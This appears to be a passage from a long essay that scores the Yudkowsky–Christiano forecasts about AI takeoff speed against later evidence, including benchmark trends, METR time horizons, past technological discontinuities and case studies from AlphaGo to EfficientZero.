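Customers' spending on AI counts against Yudkowsky's picture, and so does its timing, since companies were paying for coding assistants years before AI could do research mathematics. Shulman had gone through the American economy sector by sector and argued that regulators left plenty of room for AI, especially in software, whose internal development is almost wholly unregulated. Much of the money has come from software. Yet by November 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while world output grew at its usual rate. That resembles Yudkowsky's picture more than Christiano's, and it should seem strange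 to anyone who expected economic effects to keep pace with intellectual ability.

A more specific forecast went worse for Christiano. When Yudkowsky asked him to name things that would not happen before world output doubled within a four-year period, one of his answers was "automated researchers who can do ML experiments from 2020 without human input". In 2025 Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist-v2 had generated research questions, run machine-learning experiments and written papers about them. One of the three papers the company submitted to a workshop scored well enough for acceptance. People had chosen the general topic and picked which three papers to submit, and the experiments were small. Coding agents have become much stronger since.

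If Christiano meant routine experiments of the kind researchers ran in 2020, AI could do them while world output was still growing at about 3% a year. If he meant a complete substitute for a researcher, it is less clear that this has happened. He also allowed that such AI might appear at the start of the four-year doubling, so he would be right if output doubled by about 2030, but that would require a huge acceleration almost at once. This is the clearest case in which something he had ruled out seems to have come early.

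Both men also ruled out an AI passing a hard Turing test while the economy stayed on trend. In this test, a skilled judge tries repeatedly to tell the AI from a person and learns from each attempt. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was told to play a particular character, but their test was much easier.

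### Model size and performance

Christiano regarded any big break in the relation between a model's size and its performance as significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. His example was a change of method that improved the loss as much as making the model ten times larger, on a task that looked economically valuable. He added that he might expect one such innovation for any important task, so long as it accounted for only a minority of the total progress. Shulman chose a stricter sign, huge kinks in the loss on programming or on problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, caused by a discovery much more important than the Transformer and without any increase in computing power.

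Training models to reason comes closest. Epoch AI estimates that its average benefit is equivalent to about ten times the computation, the size Christiano named, and the gains were largest in mathematics and programming, the two areas Shulman named. But the gains appeared in test scores, not in the loss that scaling laws describe. They also did not all come from one discovery with spending held constant, because laboratories rapidly increased the computation they used for this training. Christiano had left room for one innovation of this size, but it still slightly favours Yudkowsky, who expected more such innovations.

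Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be terribly surprised if GPT-4's benchmark results stayed on trend and yet it did not seem very much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman replied that people's impressions had followed the benchmarks closely and would continue to. OpenAI reported in 2023 that people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70% of prompts. GPT-3.5 was already much better to talk to than GPT-3. Yudkowsky also thought Christiano's view implied that somebody should be willing to spend $120 million on training GPT-4, since GPT-3 had cost $12 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

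### Combined measures of capability

Cotra suggested that strong upward breaks in benchmark trends should count as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, even if he would not bet on a particular break. Individual benchmarks are easy to cherry-pick, and scores on them soon reach the maximum. Two later measures reduce these problems by combining results from many tasks.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model with capability *C* will score, on a benchmark of difficulty *D*,

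1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch fits all these numbers together to the published scores. Two models can therefore be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models connect them. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

In December 2025, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. After 20 months at the faster rate, the best models were about 12 points above the old trend, or a year and a half ahead of it. Epoch noted that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. The acceleration is the kind of upward break that Cotra described, although the lead built up over many releases.

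The index could show a jump if one model did much better than its predecessors on most tests at once. It would show little of a sudden gain in a single skill, because one test among dozens has little effect on the estimate of *C*. A model that gets nearly everything right is also hard to place on the index until harder tests exist.

METR measures how long the tasks are that AI can complete. Its researchers timed skilled people on software tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, then had models attempt the same tasks. They fit each model's chance of success at a task that takes people time *t* with

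1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *β* is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, which METR calls its time horizon. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model can work for two hours. It means that the model has even odds on work that would take a person that long.

In March 2025, METR reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. Using a revised set of tasks, published in January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of a little over four months since 2023. The horizon was about one hour in February 2025. A year later, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, an increase of nearly four doublings. At the old seven-month rate, that increase would have taken 27 months, so the model was about 15 months ahead of that trend.

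The uncertainty is larger than that lead. METR gave a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval was so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks, and too few long ones remained to estimate its horizon precisely. The ends are four doublings apart, or about a year and a half at the recent rate. An error that large could hide a jump worth a year of progress or create the appearance of one. The horizon is a good measure of the long trend, but by early 2026 it was a poor one for comparing successive models.

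### Automating AI research

Christiano expected AI to automate AI research gradually. His milestone was a system that let people and AI together improve AI twice as fast, after accounting for every bottleneck. The next doubling of speed might then take six months, and the one after that three. Yudkowsky objected that nobody could measure "real actual AI progress" well enough to say when this had happened. He also wouldn't have been surprised by a powerful prototype whose earlier versions had not automated much AI research, either because they weren't useful for it or because large companies hadn't adopted them.

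On that last point, events have matched Christiano's expectations. Companies adopted weak coding assistants and then better ones, and AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code. But writing code is only part of research. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

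In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements can be true. If ideas get harder to find as a field advances, a laboratory needs more and more effort to keep its index rising at the same rate, and AI may be supplying much of the extra effort. Progress would then be on trend only because of AI's help. But Kavukcuoglu was promoting his company's models, and he offered a judgement without figures, unlike the October report.

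Outsiders can't recompute Google's index, and its steady rise depends partly on how Google chose the units. But the index could reveal a large jump inside the company before any release, which Epoch and METR usually can't. It suggests that AI had not doubled Google's overall pace by October, so Christiano's milestone had not yet been reached, at least at Google.

The table lists the main signs. "Both allowed it" means that neither man's view made the outcome surprising.

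| Sign | Named by | Outcome by late 2026 | Which view it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50 billion spent on single AI megaprojects | Yudkowsky | Yes, if one company's programme counts | Christiano's, slightly |
| $10 trillion spent | Yudkowsky | Not yet | Neither |
| AI investment and revenue rise very fast | Christiano | Yes | Christiano's |
| Research spending leaps tenfold in a year | Christiano, against himself | No sign of it; capital spending grew about 1.7 times a year | Christiano's, slightly |
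| World output stays on trend | Yudkowsky | Yes, at 3 to 4% a year | Both allowed it |
| Nvidia's markup erodes | Christiano | Up for the whole company, unclear for AI chips | Yudkowsky's, slightly |
| Nvidia's shares lag | Christiano | Yes for a year, then far ahead of TSMC's by the end of 2025 | Neither |
| Good machine translation by 2024 | Christiano | Yes | Both allowed it |
| One-in-three chance of full self-driving from Tesla in 2024 | Christiano | It did not happen | Both allowed it |
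| AI looks very able but adds little value | Christiano, against himself | No, though the value is small next to world output | Christiano's |
| No automated machine-learning experiments before a four-year doubling of output | Christiano | AI can run at least simple ones | Yudkowsky's |
| Large break in the relation of size to performance | Christiano, against himself | Partly, with reasoning models | Yudkowsky's, slightly |
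| GPT-4 seems little smarter than GPT-3 | Yudkowsky, as a possibility | No | Christiano's, slightly |
| Strong upward breaks on benchmarks | Cotra | Faster progress from 2024, without a single large jump | Yudkowsky's, slightly |
| AI research automated gradually | Christiano | Yes, so far | Christiano's |

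## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares six systems. It leaves out the Olympiad gold medals, because there was no earlier trend to measure them against.

| System | Measure | Years ahead of trend | How crowded the field was | Change in spending | Nearest precursor | How soon others matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero, 2015–2017 | Elo | About 3, rising to about 10 | Single programmers and small teams | A large laboratory entered | In technique, a 2014 network that played without search; in performance, Crazy Stone, about five stones behind the first AlphaGo | About two years |
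| Stockfish with NNUE, 2020 | Elo | 2 to 4 | Many programmers over decades, with little money | Hardly any | In performance, Leela | Leela was already about level |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | GDT_TS on the hardest targets | 5 to 15, or 1 if the trend includes the first AlphaFold | About 100 groups, mostly small and academic | A large laboratory had entered two years earlier | In performance, the first AlphaFold | Nearly matched within eight months |
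| GPT-3, 2020 | Loss, and training computation | 0 on loss for its computation, 2 on computation | Several large laboratories | About 100 times GPT-2's cost | In technique and performance, Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model | About 15 months |
| Codex, 2021 | HumanEval | No earlier trend | Few products, several laboratories | Not public | In performance, GPT-J, with 40% of Codex's score | About nine months |
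| EfficientZero, 2021 | Practice needed at Atari | 0 to 1, on an estimated gain | A few academic teams | No known change | In technique, SPR and MuZero | DeepMind had similar results within days |

The rival to GPT-3 was Jurassic-1, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in August 2021. Google's PaLM-Coder passed Codex on HumanEval in April 2022.

### Empty fields and new entrants

Christiano expected jumps where few people had worked, or where a large laboratory took over from individuals. The two largest jumps in the table, in Go and protein structure, both followed DeepMind's entry into a field of much smaller teams. None of the other systems with a measured lead was more than about four years ahead, and none came from a rich newcomer. The number of people already working on a problem predicts jumps much less well. Hardly anyone was working on learning Atari games from two hours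 of practice, yet EfficientZero was close to trend. About a hundred groups were predicting protein structures when AlphaFold 2 beat them.

This is weak evidence that new entrants make a difference. If they made none, the two systems from new entrants would still have the two largest leads among the five measured systems one time in ten. Christiano also formed his explanation with Go in mind, so Go can't count as a test of it. Among the other four systems, AlphaFold 2 would have the largest lead by chance one time in four.

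The strongest evidence against Christiano's view would be a large jump in a field where several rich laboratories already spend all they can. GPT-3 is the closest to a test of this, and its loss was on trend for the amount of computation used. But GPT-3 cost 100 times as much as GPT-2, so the field was still far from its spending limit.

In his conversation with Yudkowsky on 14 September, Christiano said that jumps could also happen when a newcomer improves faster than everyone else. The size of the public jump then depends on whether the newcomer appears while still slightly behind or only once it is far ahead. He was betting that newcomers would appear early. DeepMind did the opposite in both fields. It announced AlphaGo after it had beaten a professional, and it had the best results at the first CASP it entered. Christiano later told a reader that large private projects could seem to appear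 suddenly in this way, but he thought this was becoming rarer.

### Where does a field end?

Another reader of the published chats objected that whether a field is "crowded" depends on where one draws its boundary. Few people were applying deep learning to Go in 2014 but a great many were writing software, and few were building heavier-than-air machines in 1903 but plenty were building balloons and airships. If a small group one day builds a dangerous AI with a new technique, a gradualist can say afterwards that nobody else was working on that technique, so the theory can never be proved wrong.

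One answer was that progress is smoother in broad fields than in narrow ones, because jumps in the parts of a broad field average out. An AI able to outproduce the rest of the world would be competing with the whole economy, so on this view the economy is the right field to consider. The objector replied that averaging works badly when a few inventions matter far more than all the others. The Manhattan Project, for example, might look like a modest advance if averaged over every kind of military technology.

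Christiano had a better reply, which was about progress on a task, whatever the method. He said he would be surprised if an obscure technique rapidly overtook the best existing one at something people care about a lot. He argued that new techniques usually start out worse than old ones, and that when the task is important, people invest in them well before they catch up. He had made a similar point in the conversation of 20 September, saying that investment in "Better Software" is no reason to expect slow progress at Go.

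This version can be proved wrong, because anyone can apply it before seeing the result. It also weakens Christiano's case somewhat, because the groups that AlphaFold 2 beat were all attempting the same task. He can point to their small budgets, but that reply implies that a field's funding matters much more than its number of teams.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky argued that a small addition to technique can greatly improve performance, and that a small improvement in performance can have a much larger effect on the world. The cases support the first claim well. Residual networks greatly strengthened AlphaGo, and adding one borrowed training objective more than doubled EfficientZero's mean score.

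In September, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might start working only after somebody told its developers about a standard training trick such as batch normalisation. Christiano said this would happen all the time to individual projects but not to the best ones, which would already have made the easy improvements. AlphaGo is a partial counterexample. It was already the best Go program in the world when residual networks, which other researchers had published, gave it about three years' worth of progress. Christiano can reply that no rival was pushing DeepMind to find this improvement sooner.

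The cases provide much less evidence for thresholds in effects. The best example of such a threshold is AlphaFold 2's use in solving crystal structures. AlphaGo passed a more famous threshold, the strength of the best human player, but hardly anything changed outside Go. Coding assistants had paying customers years before their revenue rose sharply. None of the six cases shows a small technical change suddenly transforming an industry.

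After a jump in progress, it is also as easy to explain it by a threshold as by an uncrowded field. Yudkowsky did name some thresholds beforehand, such as the first AI to reach "the real core of generality", but his examples belong to the last stage of AI progress, so they can't be tested against any of these six systems.

### The nuclear pile, the Wright Flyer and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's clearest examples of thresholds come from outside AI. The first nuclear pile to go critical, at the University of Chicago, was almost critical an hour earlier. Nuclear systems already existed, but none had produced much net power.

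Christiano called such models of AI "bonkers" and said he would love to bet against them. He argued that AI will overtake people at improving AI when it is about as fast as they are, just as human culture overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast. A reader suggested a simple model of this:

rate of progress = *H* + *r* × *A*

Here *H* is the speed at which people improve AI, *A* is the quality of the AI, and *r* is how much each unit of quality contributes to further progress. Progress is nearly linear at first and exponential later, with no jump in between. When the AI's contribution equals that of people, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model, though he expected growth to accelerate more than it predicts.

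The result depends on *r* staying constant. If *r* is close to zero until somebody adds a missing piece, and large afterwards, progress can go from human speed to something far faster with no stage in between. With his claim about a core of generality, Yudkowsky is in effect predicting that *r* will behave this way.

Yudkowsky said that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Christiano's general answer to such cases was that new machines start out poor and improve, as cars did for years before they replaced horses. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives figures that fit both men's views. The Flyer could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships.

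Early aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet. They improved for 16 years before one crossed the ocean nonstop, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner and more than a century ahead of trend. Steady progress in range had produced a huge jump in crossing times. Only people who tracked aircraft, not just ships, could have seen it coming.

Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution had not been selecting for science or industry. In November he conceded that the outcome, with one species taking almost everything, looked more like Yudkowsky's account of AI than his own. But companies can copy one another and pool their money, which species can't. He also guessed that a year of software progress was worth about a doubling of hardware, so a company a year behind could catch up by buying twice as many chips. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo set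 out to criticise Christiano's response to the human example, but moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### How often technologies jump

A handful of famous inventions can't show how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which researchers updated for years, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors, and measured each jump in years ahead of trend.

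AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them more than a century. Many came from trends too noisy or too short for a clear forecast. After excluding those, the researchers had ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. Nuclear weapons were one of the most extreme. They were about 7,000 years ahead in explosive power per unit of weight, although the researchers found no clear gain in power per dollar.

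Both sides can quote the resulting base rates. By Grace's count, 32% of the trends had at least one clear jump of more than a century's worth of progress. On average, a trend had only about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in a given year, or roughly 2% over 20 years. But the jumps were so large that they accounted for about 14% of all progress.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the researchers collected about 90 suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then chose measures that seemed likely to contain jumps and had usable data. They described the sample as heavily skewed and its results as a loose upper bound.

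A separate count used 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list to try to avoid this problem. It found a big jump in 12 of them and estimated that about four would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard. That is 8% instead of 32%, though the count relied on one person's quick reading of each technology's history.

AI Impacts (2015) separates features of a product, such as a ship's size, from rough measures of how well it does its main job. Eleven of the 16 feature trends had a jump of more than a century's progress at the previous rate, but none of the six performance trends did. If performance trends were as likely to jump this much as feature trends, the chance of seeing no such jump in all six would be less than one in a thousand. This supports Christiano's view that progress is smoother on whatever people are trying hardest to improve. However, the calculation treats the trends as independent,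 and several measured the same buildings or ocean crossings.

Shulman thought the survey supported Christiano too, and noted that the country with the most money to spend had built the first nuclear weapons. In a discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, contributors disagreed about what caused the jump to nuclear weapons. One thought it was a mistake to credit only the physics of a chain reaction, since scaling up uranium and plutonium production was also necessary. Another rejected that criticism.

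The survey is hard to apply to AI because AI progresses so much in a year. Training computation was doubling about every six months, so a sudden ten-thousandfold increase would be only 6.6 years ahead of trend, and AI Impacts would not have counted it as a jump. An AI could therefore have enormous effects while falling far short of the survey's hundred-year standard, so the rarity of hundred-year jumps is less reassuring than it looks.

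Grace also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends with a sharp change in that rate, 14 had at least one that coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds for AI, the faster progress after a jump may matter more than the jump itself.

### Hindsight and the need for many forecasts

In his commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky complained that people can always find some continuous step in a process, and argued that events can still affect them discontinuously. His example was the attacks of 11 September 2001. He said that a smaller attack, with someone flying a small plane into a building and killing 100 people, need not have happened a year earlier, and that even if it had, the world would not have reacted a tenth as strongly.

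Christiano thought Yudkowsky was the one relying on hindsight. He told Yudkowsky that to claim later events as a victory, "you've got to be able to say something in advance". In November he added that Yudkowsky could not win much by citing isolated events that Christiano gave a 10% chance, unless Yudkowsky had given them a higher probability.

Counting only trends and forecasts that existed beforehand as evidence doesn't automatically favour gradualists. AlphaGo broke a previously recorded trend, and AlphaFold 2 and Minerva arrived well ahead of published forecasts, while GPT-3's loss stayed close to the published curve. But people are more likely to look up old forecasts after a startling result, so these four cases aren't a fair sample.

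A fair test needs a list of forecasts chosen in advance. Suppose again that the jumpy view gives each benchmark a 30% chance of a large jump within the decade and the gradualist view gives it 10%. With 30 independent benchmarks, the likelihood ratio after *j* jumps is

3^*j* × (7/9)^(30 − *j*)

| Jumps among 30 benchmarks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 3, as the gradualist view expects | 33 to 1 for the gradualist view |
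| 6 | 1.8 to 1 for the jumpy view |
| 9, as the jumpy view expects | 100 to 1 for the jumpy view |

A single jump is weak evidence, since even gradualists expect three on the list. On average, it takes about 20 such forecasts to reach 20-to-1 odds in favor of the correct view if that is the jumpy view, or about 26 if it is the gradualist view.

The number of forecasts needed to tell the two views apart grows quickly as the views get closer. If the probability for each benchmark under the jumpy view is 15% instead of 30%, roughly 250 forecasts are needed. Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on terms for only one bet.

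Benchmarks aren't independent, so a long list of them provides less evidence than its length suggests. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 came from the same laboratory, and one improvement to the Transformer can raise scores on dozens of tests at once.

### From one task to general AI

Even a well-measured jump in Go is evidence about general AI only if general AI would jump for similar reasons. Christiano put the chance of the kind of takeoff Yudkowsky imagined at 10 to 20%. Suppose someone starts at 15% and sees three jumps in narrow tasks. If each jump is three times as likely to be seen when such a takeoff is coming as when it isn't, the probability rises to 83%. If the causes of those jumps mostly don't carry over to general AI, and each is only 1.2 times as likely, it rises to 23%.

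The best argument against applying these cases to general AI is that general ability is made up of many abilities. A ten-year jump in one of a hundred equally important tasks advances the average by about five weeks. Rich companies are also unlikely to neglect general AI the way they neglected Go. For both reasons, progress in general AI should be smoother than progress in most of its parts.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that many abilities may rest on the same mechanism. People learned chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear engineering with brains that had not evolved separately for each. When DeepMind announced AlphaGo in January 2016, he took the result as a sign that human intelligence is not very complicated and that existing algorithms were touching on its foundations. He suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in machine programming. AI did become far better at programming, but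 its benchmark scores rose in many steps.

Averaging over a hundred tasks doesn't smooth out a jump if one change improves all of them together. This is more likely now than in AlphaGo's time, because a single model now translates, writes code and proves theorems. The most relevant precedents are therefore improvements that models share across tasks, such as the Transformer and training to reason. Both were worth far fewer years of combined progress in methods and computation than the jump in Go. Gradualists can fairly say that the changes most like a jump in general AI have been modest so far. But there have been only a few such changes, and Yudkowsky expected the decisive one to come from a mechanism that none of these systems had.
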